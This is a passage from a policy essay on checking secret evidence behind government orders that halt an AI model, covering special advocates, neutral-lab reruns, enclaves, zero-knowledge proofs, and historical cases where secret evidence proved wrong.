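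Ouseley concluded that the Act was working broadly as Parliament intended and had helped claimants as well as the government. His terms of reference did not let him consider whether closed hearings should exist. He agreed with many of the special advocates' practical complaints. Their training had almost stopped during the period, and in Northern Ireland some had to travel to remote government buildings to read the evidence. The searchable database of secret judgments that ministers had promised had not worked for years. The Royal Courts of Justice in London held paper copies in a secure room, but no advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

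Most damages claims were settled, often after the special advocates and the government knew what the judge would see but before the claimant received anything new. Ouseley therefore recommended that special advocates take part in settlement talks. The same gap in information would be a serious weakness for a developer, whose own lawyers might accept restrictions on a model without knowing that the secret evidence was poor, because the special advocate who knew could not tell them.

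Thirty-three special advocates had made their case in a joint submission, described in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). In April 2024, 25 advocates, including 16 senior barristers, wrote to the Attorney General. By then, according to McCullough (2024), himself a special advocate, a substantial majority of advocates were declining new appointments because the government had failed to support the system. The government responded to Ouseley's report that May, about two and a half years after he submitted it. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) complained that it had rejected some important recommendations and accepted others without dates or concrete steps. He would not return until it had carried them out.

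The advocates stand to gain from better conditions, but Ouseley reached much the same view of their resources. Their refusal also shows that the arrangement is fragile, because a government that wants to rely on secret evidence needs independent lawyers willing to read it, and those lawyers can withdraw.

Canada has continued to extend the system. In *Canada v. Harkat* (2014), its Supreme Court upheld the special advocates that Parliament had introduced after *Charkaoui*. The Court told judges to be generous in letting advocates contact the person they represent, and required an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure to that person. A 2024 law created a general procedure for secret evidence when someone asks the federal courts to review a government decision, which could include an order to halt an AI model. The judge may appoint a special counsel to protect the interests of the excluded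 party, but does not have to.

### A technical expert for the court

An expert can repeat a test whose result a lawyer could only question. In the pump case, the expert could run the code on a pump built in 2022, or try the same request on the current chatbot with its safeguards on. Either test would expose a mistake that a judge and two barristers might miss.

Special advocates may already call expert witnesses in closed hearings, but Ouseley knew of only one case in which they had. Surveillance law has better models. Since 2015 the secret US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outsiders to give it technical advice. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance, has a standing panel of technology advisers. Ordinary American judges can also appoint experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but the rule requires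 the expert to tell both sides any findings, so a court would have to adapt it for secret evidence.

The larger obstacle is that an American judge who reviews only the administrative record may refuse to consider a new test, just as the *Jifry* judges refused the pilots' late evidence. The expert could still explain the existing record, for instance by pointing out that it does not identify the model version. The judge could then send the case back to the agency to fill the gap. In Britain, the expert could help show that the minister had not taken reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts, which is a recognized ground for challenging a decision.

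Bringing in the expert before the case reaches court would be better still. An agency could give an independent tester the secret report on the day it issues an order and add the test results to the record, whatever they are. The judge would then have more than one side's evidence to consider.

Finding a suitable expert is difficult because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the developer, its rivals or the government, and vetting can take months. The expert's past employers and investments should be public, and the court should pay the fee. The expert's role should also be limited. Someone who can show that code disables a pump has no special ability to judge whether an intercepted message is genuine, so a case that includes both kinds of evidence needs a special advocate as well.

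### Making the government disclose or give up the point

None of these readers can force the government to disclose anything, but criminal courts in the United States can put pressure on it to do so. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge decides whether a defendant needs particular classified information for the defence. The government can offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the relevant facts, if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses to disclose the information, the judge normally dismisses the charges. If that would be excessive, the judge can dismiss only some of them, decide a particular issue against the government or exclude a witness's testimony.

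The British rule for civil cases is similar but applies less often, because judges usually have to let the government withhold material that would be harmful to disclose. If the judge refuses permission, the government can still keep the item secret but may not rely on it. If the item would help the other side, the judge can make the government concede the point. According to Ouseley's report for the Ministry of Justice, the government has never withheld material after a judge refused permission, though the threat of the rule may have influenced some settlements. In *Harkat*, the Canadian court likewise held that ministers must withdraw evidence if keeping it secret would deny the person the minimum disclosure, even if this ends the case.

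Keeping the evidence for a halt order secret may mean that a dangerous model goes back on sale, much as secrecy in a criminal trial may let a guilty person go free. Britain faced a similar problem after the ruling in AF's case, when the Home Secretary revoked his control order rather than disclose more, although the government had considered him dangerous enough to restrict for years. The police can watch a man after such an order ends, but nobody could keep track of everyone using a chatbot as closely.

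We can test the rule with the invented figures used earlier to value a developer's answer. In that example, given the report, the model had a 47% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would do $50 million of damage a day, and a halt cost $10 million a day. Restarting the model would therefore cause about $23.5 million of expected damage a day and save $10 million. That is a net loss of about $13.5 million a day, or about $400 million over the 30 days the order would have lasted. If officials disclosed the evidence instead, the developer's answer would be worth about $80 million. So the rule would do more good than harm only if it led officials to disclose in at least five cases out of six.

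If a quick retest let the government replace the secret report within three days with evidence it was willing to show, the net loss from a restart would fall to about $40 million. The rule would then be worthwhile even if officials disclosed in only about a third of cases. A judge could avoid most of the remaining loss by keeping the order in force for those three days. The EU court did something similar for Kadi's freeze, though it allowed three months.

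The American law also suggests a partial concession. If the government will not disclose its evidence about pumps, the judge could treat that allegation as unproved and leave in place any part of the order that has other support. The developer might have to keep blocking requests about pump controllers, which would be a small burden, but it could restore the rest of the service.

That leaves cases in which the danger is grave, the evidence is a human source and no test can replace it. A strict rule would probably fail here, because few judges would punish the government for protecting an informant by restarting a model that might help someone make a pathogen. The judge could let the halt continue but make the government pay the developer's losses. Officials would then have a reason to ask whether keeping the secret was worth the money. LetterOne's case, *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor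 of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026), which the UK Supreme Court scheduled for hearing on November 10, concerns the related question of whether the state must ensure that an owner recovers the market value of what it is forced to sell. But compensating the developer would not help its customers or reveal whether the order was a mistake.

### When the developer already has cleared staff

A large AI laboratory may have dozens of employees whom the government trusts with its secrets, whereas Jifry and AF had no such colleagues. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon excluded it, so it had already passed the vetting that makes closed hearings slow to arrange. A laboratory with a secure room could receive a report the same evening.

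The developer's engineers would also understand the evidence better than any lawyer. An engineer who saw the pump transcript could recognize the old version from its style or settings, check the company's logs and try the request on the current model. If the report was right, she could start fixing the problem. In June, officials could have asked Anthropic for two or three cleared engineers before the Commerce Department sent its letter.

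American rules require anyone who sees classified evidence to have both a clearance and a "need to know", which officials decide. Officials could reasonably find that an engineer needs to know what her company's model did, but they should not show her evidence from an informant who might be her colleague. It is safer to show that evidence to an outside special advocate. So the government should give test results to the company's engineers and intelligence about people to the advocate.

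Cleared employees also have divided loyalties, because they depend on the company for their pay and on the government for their clearance. An engineer who contradicts an agency may fear losing that clearance, so officials should promise not to suspend an employee's clearance during the case without telling the judge why. Some evidence suggests that dependence on company pay is manageable. From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, paid for a British centre where cleared staff examined its equipment under government supervision, and the centre's oversight board later published severe criticism of Huawei's software.

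An engineer cleared to see the evidence still could not explain everything to her managers. She might tell them that the company should appeal, or should stop fighting, without being able to say why, and they would have to decide how far to trust her. Foreign employees usually could not take part at all, even if they had built the safeguard in question. A start-up would have no cleared engineers, so it would need an outside expert. If the government had not cleared a panel of experts before issuing the order, the model might be obsolete by the time one could read the file.

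## Checking a confidential test result without revealing the test

Unlike an informant's account of a meeting, a test result can usually be reproduced. Anyone with the same model, settings and questions can repeat the test, and doing so will often reveal a mistake about the version, the safeguards or the success rate.

Rerunning the test will rarely produce the same transcript. Models choose their words partly at random, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that the arithmetic also changes slightly with the software and with how a computer groups its requests. One different word can change everything after it. The success rate over many attempts should stay roughly the same, so a reviewer should compare success rates. A halt order should also require the developer to preserve the exact version the agency tested, because nobody can rerun the test on a model the developer has replaced.

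The agency wants to keep its test questions secret, and the developer wants to keep its model weights secret. There are ways to check the result despite this, some much easier than others.

### Fixing the file on the first day

The cheapest safeguard takes a few seconds. When it issues the order, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of its evidence file without revealing them:

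1. The agency puts everything it relied on into one file, *m*.
2. A computer generates a long random number, *r*.
3. The computer feeds both into a public hash function, *H*, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 64 characters. The result is *c = H(m, r)*.
4. The agency prints *c* in the order and keeps *m* and *r* secret.
5. Months later, a judge or special advocate receives *m* and *r* and runs the same function. If the result is *c*, the file is the one the agency had on the first day. If anyone has changed even a comma, the string will be completely different.

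Cryptographers call the two useful properties hiding and binding. Hiding means that *c* reveals nothing about the file, and it depends on the random number *r*. If the file contained only the sentence "The code worked in 30 of 40 attempts" and *c* were computed without *r*, the developer could try every plausible pair of numbers in that sentence until one produced *c*. Binding means that the agency cannot produce a second file that gives the same *c*. With SHA-256, finding two such files would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer can make.

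*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind for American surveillance orders. It builds on a proposal about secret laws in Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. Judges often seal orders that make technology companies hand over a user's data, and then forget to unseal them. In the 2018 design, the judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with the date the seal expires. When the police send their request to the company, they post a commitment to the request and a proof that it matches a judge's order, without revealing either document. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order and check that it is the original.

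Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can force people to record the truth. If the police and a company worked together, they could post nothing or post consistent lies. A halt order has the same problem. If an analyst misreads a percentage, as a Pentagon analyst did in WuXi's case, the commitment will preserve the error.

A published commitment would still let a reviewer detect reasons that officials added later. The Pentagon's four-page memorandum about Anthropic was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the exclusion, so a file containing the memorandum could not have matched a commitment published with the announcement. If the Commerce Department had published a commitment on June 12, a reviewer could now check whether the file already contained the official assessment that Kessler later described to Congress.

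The agency should publish only one commitment per order, because an agency that published twenty could later reveal whichever suited it best. It can build that commitment from separate codes for each document, so that it could show the developer one document and prove it is original without revealing the rest. If the agency loses the file or the random number, the court should treat the evidence as missing.

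### Showing a random sample of the questions

The simplest way to let a developer check a secret test is to show the developer part of it. The judge should draw the questions at random, because the agency would be tempted to pick its best ones. Before the draw, the agency commits to every question, answer and score, so it can't replace an awkward one afterward.

Suppose a test has 600 questions, as DualChem does, and the judge draws 20. If the agency scored a tenth of the answers wrongly, the sample would include at least one of these mistakes about 88% of the time. The developer can also try the 20 questions on its own copy of the model. The agency can then no longer rely on those questions, about 3% of its test, because the developer might train on them.

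Agencies have good reason to worry about test questions leaking into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. An agency can prepare for disclosure by writing spare questions. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed.

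### A rerun by a neutral laboratory

If the agency will not show the developer any questions, it can give them to a laboratory independent of both. CAISI would be a poor choice for an order from the Commerce Department, because it belongs to the department. Britain's AI Security Institute has the skills, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. But the institute has run joint tests with its American counterpart, so a developer might question its independence. The evaluator should agree on the model version, safeguards, number of attempts and scoring rules with both sides before starting. The people who mark the answers should not know which model wrote them.

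In a hypothetical example, a laboratory draws 50 tasks at random from a secret pool. Each task is to write code that disables a simulated pump controller. The laboratory gives the same 50 tasks to the halted model and to a comparison model still on sale.

| Model | Tasks solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted model | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| Comparator | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11–33% |

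The intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, give the plausible range for each model's success rate on the whole pool. They do not overlap, and the true gap between the models is probably between 21 and 55 percentage points. Without the judge or the developer reading any of the questions, a court could conclude that the halted model is better at these tasks and that a lucky draw does not explain the difference. It could check the agency's figure in the same way. If the secret report gave a success rate of 65%, the rerun supports it. If the report gave 90%, either the report is wrong or the agency tested something else.

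If the comparator had solved 25 tasks, the halted model might have been anywhere from 9 percentage points worse to 28 points better, so neither the agency nor the developer could have used the result to show whether the model added any danger. Even a test of 200 tasks would barely distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one of 50%.

The original result still does not show that the halted model is dangerous. If every task in the pool involves a type of pump that nobody has sold since 2019, the 60% score is accurate but may hardly matter. Drawing tasks at random prevents the laboratory from picking favourable ones but cannot correct a badly chosen pool. The developer should therefore see a description of the tasks and the scoring rule, and be able to dispute them, even if it never sees the tasks themselves. An attacker may need only one success, so the comparator, which solves 20% of the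 tasks, may already be dangerous. If it is, halting the other model achieves little.

A rerun can also miss a real problem. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a rerun of 50 attempts will miss it about 95% of the time. The laboratory would need roughly 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When the agency reports a rare event, it should therefore give the laboratory the exact prompts and settings that produced it.

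The laboratory also needs access to the model. If it sends its questions through the developer's ordinary service, they arrive on the developer's computers in plain text, and the agency has to trust the developer's promise not to keep them. The developer could instead hand over the weights, but these are expensive to produce, and rivals and foreign governments would like to steal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* treats both concerns as legitimate. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

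### A secret test on a secret model

The developer and the laboratory can both keep their secrets if the test runs inside an enclave, a sealed computing environment that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. It also uses a permanent secret, installed at the factory, to sign a fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. The developer and the laboratory each compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If the two match, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the laboratory its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

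In August 2026, Google reported the first test of this kind on a leading company's private model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The non-profit group AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from MLCommons's reserve, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own set of prompts. OpenMined, which supplied the software, explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the prompts or the answers and that the evaluators could not see the weights. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

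Sealing a model now adds little computing. Trask and colleagues put the increase at under 5%, though they take that figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that newer chips can run sealed models almost as fast as unsealed ones once engineers adjust the software. Earlier enclaves without graphics chips cost far more to use. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed model scored 51% on a general knowledge test, against 59% for the uncompressed version, so a developer could fairly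 object that such a test had not measured the model it sells.

The Google pilot had weaknesses that would matter more in a dispute. Google could not rewrite all of its code in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and checked the software fingerprint. This was reasonable between cooperating organizations, but an agency that had just halted Google's model would want to use a cloud that Google didn't run. The model also fitted on one graphics chip, while the largest models need many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in 2025, warned that existing hardware might not be secure enough for tests between rival states. An intelligence agency may have the same concern about its classified questions and insist on running the test in its own building.

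According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does. An agency and the main developers could settle both in advance. If they start only after an order, the legal negotiations may outlast an 18-day suspension like Fable 5's.

Enclaves could also help at the end of a halt, by showing that the version the developer puts back on sale is the one that was retested. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave signs a record that ties the test result to a fingerprint of the model, so users can check that they are using the model that was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, calls proof of which version is running technically tractable and commercially useful.

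### Zero-knowledge proofs

Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and shows that a statement is true without showing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he knows that the colours differ, but he has not learned what colour either ball is.

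The developer of an AI model publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. With each answer, the developer can supply a proof that the committed model gave that answer to that question. The software turns the model's calculations into a large set of equations and checks random combinations of them, so a false number anywhere would almost certainly make the proof fail. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests using such proofs to certify a model's benchmark scores while keeping its weights private, although one of the systems it describes reveals the model's architecture.

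These proofs do not hide the questions from the developer, because whoever makes the proof needs both the question and the weights. An enclave is therefore better for running a secret test on a private model. Proofs could be more useful for checking tips. If developers attached them to ordinary answers, an informant could hand in a transcript with its proof, and a judge could check which model wrote it without alerting the developer. For models whose weights anyone can download, the agency could make the proof itself and show that the model gave a particular answer without revealing the question.

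The technology has improved quickly. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) stated that making a full proof typically took at least 1,000 times as much computing as the original calculation. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still judged that proofs took too much computing to use on the largest models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model with about 400 billion parameters. Its overhead is given in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Wang had designed proofs for an even larger model a year earlier, in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), but timed only some of its components.

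| System | Model | Reported cost | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times overhead | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the ordinary running time | No |
| ZK-DeepSeek (Wang) | Parts of DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion in full | 57 hours for one matrix multiplication | Yes |
| Random checks (Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, about 7 billion | Milliseconds | No |

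The random checks take little computation because they cover only a small part of the calculation. The developer commits to every intermediate number, and the checker follows a random path back from the answer to the question, redoing the arithmetic at each step. This should catch a developer that secretly substituted a very different model, but it might miss a small change to the model.

Cost is no longer the main obstacle to proving test results for medium-sized models. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens. If each question and its answer fit within 4,096 tokens, proving a 50-question test would take about 77 minutes on one graphics chip and cost about $3.

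A bigger limitation is that these systems prove results about a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token about 86% of the time. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 2 percentage points of the originals. But if a dispute depended on one transcript, the developer could say that the model it sells would have answered differently. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof covers a single token, according to Solberg, whose system competes with it. The record of an AI agent breaking into a computer network is usually far longer than 1,024 tokens.

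### Evidence that nobody can rerun

None of these methods can test a human source. In the water-pump case, a commitment would show that the agency had not rewritten the intercepted message after hearing the developer's answer. Someone with access to the secret file would still have to question everything else about the message.

A successful rerun could make a weak source look more reliable than it is. Suppose the source claims that a hostile group will use the chatbot against pumps this weekend, and the laboratory confirms that the chatbot can disable them. This adds no evidence that the group exists or plans an attack, because someone who invented the plot could have learned what the chatbot can do from ordinary use. The judge should ask whether the confirmed danger justifies the halt by itself, and treat the weekend attack as a separate claim that still needs evidence.

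## Recognising a mistaken order: how errors in secret evidence came to light

Mistakes in evidence that nobody can rerun have come to light when somebody questioned the official behind the file, gave the accused a detail to check, read the document properly, or visited the place it described. This usually took years.

### Questioning the people behind the file

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian, was finishing a doctorate at Stanford in January 2005 when police at San Francisco airport handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. She was on the no-fly list. An official told her later that day that her name had been removed, and she flew out the next day. But the US government soon revoked her visa, and she could not return.

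Ibrahim sued in 2006, and the government fought for years to avoid telling her why it had listed her. In April 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder swore that disclosing the information "could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm to national security", as The Intercept (2014) reported. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's decision in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), an FBI agent had put her on the list by mistake in 2004, when he ticked the boxes on a form the wrong way round. He discovered the error eight years later, when he gave evidence under oath.

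The judge had read the classified documents in private and upheld nearly all the government's secrecy claims. But a wrongly ticked form can look just like a correct one, and the agent knew what he had meant. A reviewer should therefore question whoever wrote the key document, even when it looks fine.

The mistake also remained in other databases after it was corrected, because agencies had copied the entry. The judge compared it to "a bad credit report that will never go away" and ordered the agencies to search all their lists and certify that they had fixed them. An agency that lifts a halt order should likewise tell every cloud provider and foreign government that received the accusation. The judge let two later visa refusals in Ibrahim's case stand because the reasons were state secrets, so nobody outside the government could check those reasons.

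Ellen Knauff, a German-born Jewish woman who had worked for the American military government in Germany and married an American veteran, waited more than three years to be admitted to the United States. When she reached New York in August 1948, officials took her to Ellis Island, and that October the attorney general excluded her without a hearing, citing "confidential information". The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion by four votes to three. In dissent, Justice Robert Jackson warned that secrecy protects informers who are "malevolent" or "misinformed".

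Newspapers took up her case, and the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill to admit her. In March 1951 the immigration service held a hearing, which gave the public its first indication of the case against her, Time reported. Three witnesses called her a security risk, but none had personal knowledge of any spying, according to Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress. He writes that an appeals board found this was all hearsay and ordered her admission, which the attorney general approved in November. The board found that the government had no adequate evidence, not that she was innocent. Officials could have discovered the lack of evidence in 1948 by asking each witness how he knew.

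### Giving the accused a place and a date

Hany Kiareldeen, a Palestinian living in New Jersey, could answer the case against him because part of it was specific. Officers arrested him in March 1998 for overstaying a student visa, and the immigration service gave a judge classified evidence that he belonged to a terrorist group. Kiareldeen received five FBI summaries. The most detailed was just over two pages and named no source, but it alleged that he had hosted a meeting at his home in Nutley about a week before the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

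He produced evidence that he had not lived in Nutley at the time. An expert on the bombing testified that she had found no record of phone calls between him and the plotters. He also suggested that his former wife was the source. He said her accusations of domestic violence had led to about six arrests, none of which prosecutors had pursued. The immigration judge repeatedly asked the government for witnesses, but it produced none, even in private.

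That judge ordered his release in April 1999, but the immigration service appealed and kept him in jail. Walls freed him that October in *Kiareldeen v. Reno*, after he had been held for 19 months. If the summary had accused Kiareldeen only of "links to terrorism", he could not have used his old address to rebut it.

### Reading the document

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on a highly secret mission. When the trial judge asked to read the report himself, the government refused again, so he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows damages. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed his decision without reading the report. The widows then settled for 75% of the original award.

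Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. In 2000 she found online that the Air Force had declassified its accident reports, and she ordered the one on the crash. It was mostly about an engine fire and heat shields that the Air Force should have fitted. Fisher, in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, argues that the government misled the courts. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States of America*, disagreed, reasoning that the Air Force's claim could reasonably be read as covering the workings of the bomber. He added that the report mentioned the electronics squadron and the altitude the mission required.

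Aldisert may be right that nobody lied. But a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have withheld those details and released the pages about the engine, and the widows would not have had to settle without those pages.

The Pentagon mistakenly listed the drug-services company WuXi AppTec, and a judge blocked the listing two months later, in August 2026. The department had given three grounds for the listing and misdescribed its sources in all of them. In the first, it mistook a fund's holding in WuXi for a share of the whole company. As further support, it cited a second article about an "undisclosed investment", but that article described the same shares.

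The other two grounds were ties to universities under a Chinese defence agency and to the Chinese army. Both were based on one ministry's list of approved drug studies. The Pentagon's internal report claimed that WuXi had obtained the approvals and run the studies with the universities and an army hospital. But the list had a separate column for each role, and WuXi appeared only in the column for outside laboratories. The applicant for the army hospital study was Novo Nordisk, a European drug company.

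WuXi could show all this because the relevant record was open and drew only on web posts and a government list. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia contrasted WuXi's case with *Strait Shipbrokers v. Blinken* (2021), a sanctions dispute in which some of the evidence might have been classified and the judge refused to intervene early.

### Going to look

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the claim came almost entirely from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American officials circulated about 100 reports of what he had said. Other informants seemed to confirm his story. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had found in May 2002 that one of them was a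 fabricator, but it failed to withdraw his reports.

After the invasion, investigators visited the places Curveball had described and spoke to people who knew him. He had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the laboratories. At one site, a wall blocked the route he said the trucks had used. Satellite pictures had shown the wall before the war, but analysts explained it away. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, about four years after the first ones arrived.

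An outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, found another mistake about Iraq much sooner. Since October 2002, American agencies had held copies of papers about a supposed sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. They gave the papers to the IAEA in February 2003, and about a month later the IAEA announced that they were forgeries. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years earlier.

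The attack on the al-Shifa factory in Sudan is still disputed. American missiles destroyed it on August 20, 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies. Officials cited a soil sample that contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The CIA concluded that only VX production could explain the amount, according to The New York Review of Books. But Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that officials had released almost no details supporting the finding. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that the sample showed only that the chemical had been there months before the attack.

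A chemist hired by the owner's lawyers later found no trace of EMPTA in soil from the site. In 2001 a former al-Qaeda member's testimony suggested that the weapons work might have been at another compound a few miles away. The United States has never withdrawn its claim, but when the owner sued in 1999 over about $24 million that the Treasury had frozen, the Treasury released the money instead of defending the freeze. If officials had given half the soil sample to an independent laboratory, they might have settled the question within weeks.

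### When the secret evidence was right

Judith Coplon's case shows that a government can lose in court even when its accusation is correct. The FBI arrested Coplon, a US Justice Department employee, in 1949 while she was meeting a Soviet official. An appeals court overturned her New York conviction in 1950, partly because the FBI had no arrest warrant and partly because the trial judge had read wiretap records that her lawyers could not see. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "her guilt is plain" but that she was entitled to see the evidence. Prosecutors never retried her.

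The FBI had originally identified her from decoded Soviet telegrams, which it disclosed only to a small circle. The National Security Agency began publishing the telegrams in 1995, and they confirmed that she had been a Soviet agent. The secret evidence was correct, and officials had a good reason to hide it, because the same telegrams were helping them find other spies.

Disclosure has also destroyed sources. In May 1927 the British government broke off relations with the Soviet Union and justified the decision by reading decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament. The Soviet government then switched to ciphers that Britain could not break, and for years British codebreakers could not read most of its important diplomatic traffic.

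Smaller disclosures can be harmful too. Before a terrorism trial in New York in 1995, prosecutors gave the defence an unclassified list of people they suspected of involvement. According to Michael Mukasey, the trial judge and later attorney general, the list reached Osama bin Laden in Sudan within days, and he learned from it that investigators knew of his connection to the case. A developer that receives the name of a suspicious customer could do similar damage by closing the account too soon, so officials should also tell it what to do with the name.

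### Counts that come closer to an error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from the known mistakes, because nobody knows how many others are still secret, and evidence that was right tends to stay secret as well. Somebody would have to check every file in a group, or a random sample of them. The available counts mostly show how often people won a case or left a list.

Between 2001 and 2005 Britain certified and detained 16 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists. Its Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that hears secret evidence with special advocates, cancelled just one certificate because the evidence was too weak. The man, known as M, had spent about 16 months in detention. The government needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion, which the tribunal did not consider a demanding test, so the low rate of reversals could mean either that the evidence was good or that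 the test was easy to pass.

The Guantánamo cases show how much outcomes depend on the way judges assess the government's evidence. From 2008, federal judges decided whether the government could keep holding the prisoners. Researchers at Seton Hall University's law school found in 2012 that prisoners had won 59% of the first 34 cases. After the D.C. Circuit told judges in 2010 to look at the government's evidence more favourably, prisoners won one of the next 12, or 8%. The government's weakest cases may have been heard first, but its evidence is unlikely to have improved enough to explain the whole drop. A reviewer who quotes a success rate should therefore say what the government had to prove.

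Some people held on secret evidence win in court because the procedure was unfair, which leaves open whether the accusation was true. In 1999 campaigners estimated that the US immigration service was holding as many as two dozen Arab suspects on secret evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Evidence Keeps Suspects Behind Bars*. Kiareldeen and Mazen Al-Najjar were among several who won in court, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Secret-evidence laws may crumble in light of day* shows that Al-Najjar's judge ruled on whether his hearing had been fair.

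The annulment of an EU sanctions listing can also be temporary. The EU's General Court annulled the National Iranian Tanker Company's listing in 2014 because the EU had not supported its claims with evidence. The EU listed the company again in 2015 on revised grounds, and the courts upheld the new listing. A count of annulments would include that company but not anyone who could not afford to sue.

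Removals from American lists are even harder to interpret. The Treasury takes people off its sanctions list when it has mistaken their identity, but also when they change their behaviour or die. WuXi's removal from the Pentagon's list followed proven mistakes, yet the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that another office could still restrict the company by a separate route. Any error rate also depends on which listings are counted. In early 2021 the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies had 44 names, and a judge blocked the listings of two of them, Xiaomi and Luokung, for weak evidence. That is under 5% of the list, but he had ruled on no other listings.

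The most useful count comes from auditors who chose the files themselves. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 25 applications to the secret court that approves surveillance, which normally hears only the government's side. He found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25, with an average of about 20 in each. The department, which had an interest in lower figures, then reviewed his full sample of 29 and reported two serious errors. It said neither made the surveillance unlawful. The share of bad applications was therefore 100%, about 7% or zero, depending on whether a bad application is one with any apparent error, a serious error, or an error that made the surveillance unlawful.

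An inspector with clearance could audit halt orders in the same way and publish only the totals. There would be few orders to audit, so the result would be rough. If 6 orders in a random sample of 30 were mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 37%. The audit would still be better evidence than a handful of famous cases, and it would include mistakes that no developer had been able to challenge.

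### Warning signs

A judge or inspector who has to decide about one order cannot wait for an audit. The past cases suggest five things to look for:

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything comes from one source | Six findings about WuXi's partners came from one ministry list | The source is very reliable |
| The reasons keep changing | Officials gave several reasons for attacking al-Shifa | New evidence has arrived |
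| The reasons are dated after the decision | The Pentagon's report on WuXi came more than three months after it first published its conclusion | An earlier draft exists |
| Officials act as if the danger were slight | The FBI closed its criminal case on Kiareldeen while he was still in jail | A criminal case needs stronger proof |
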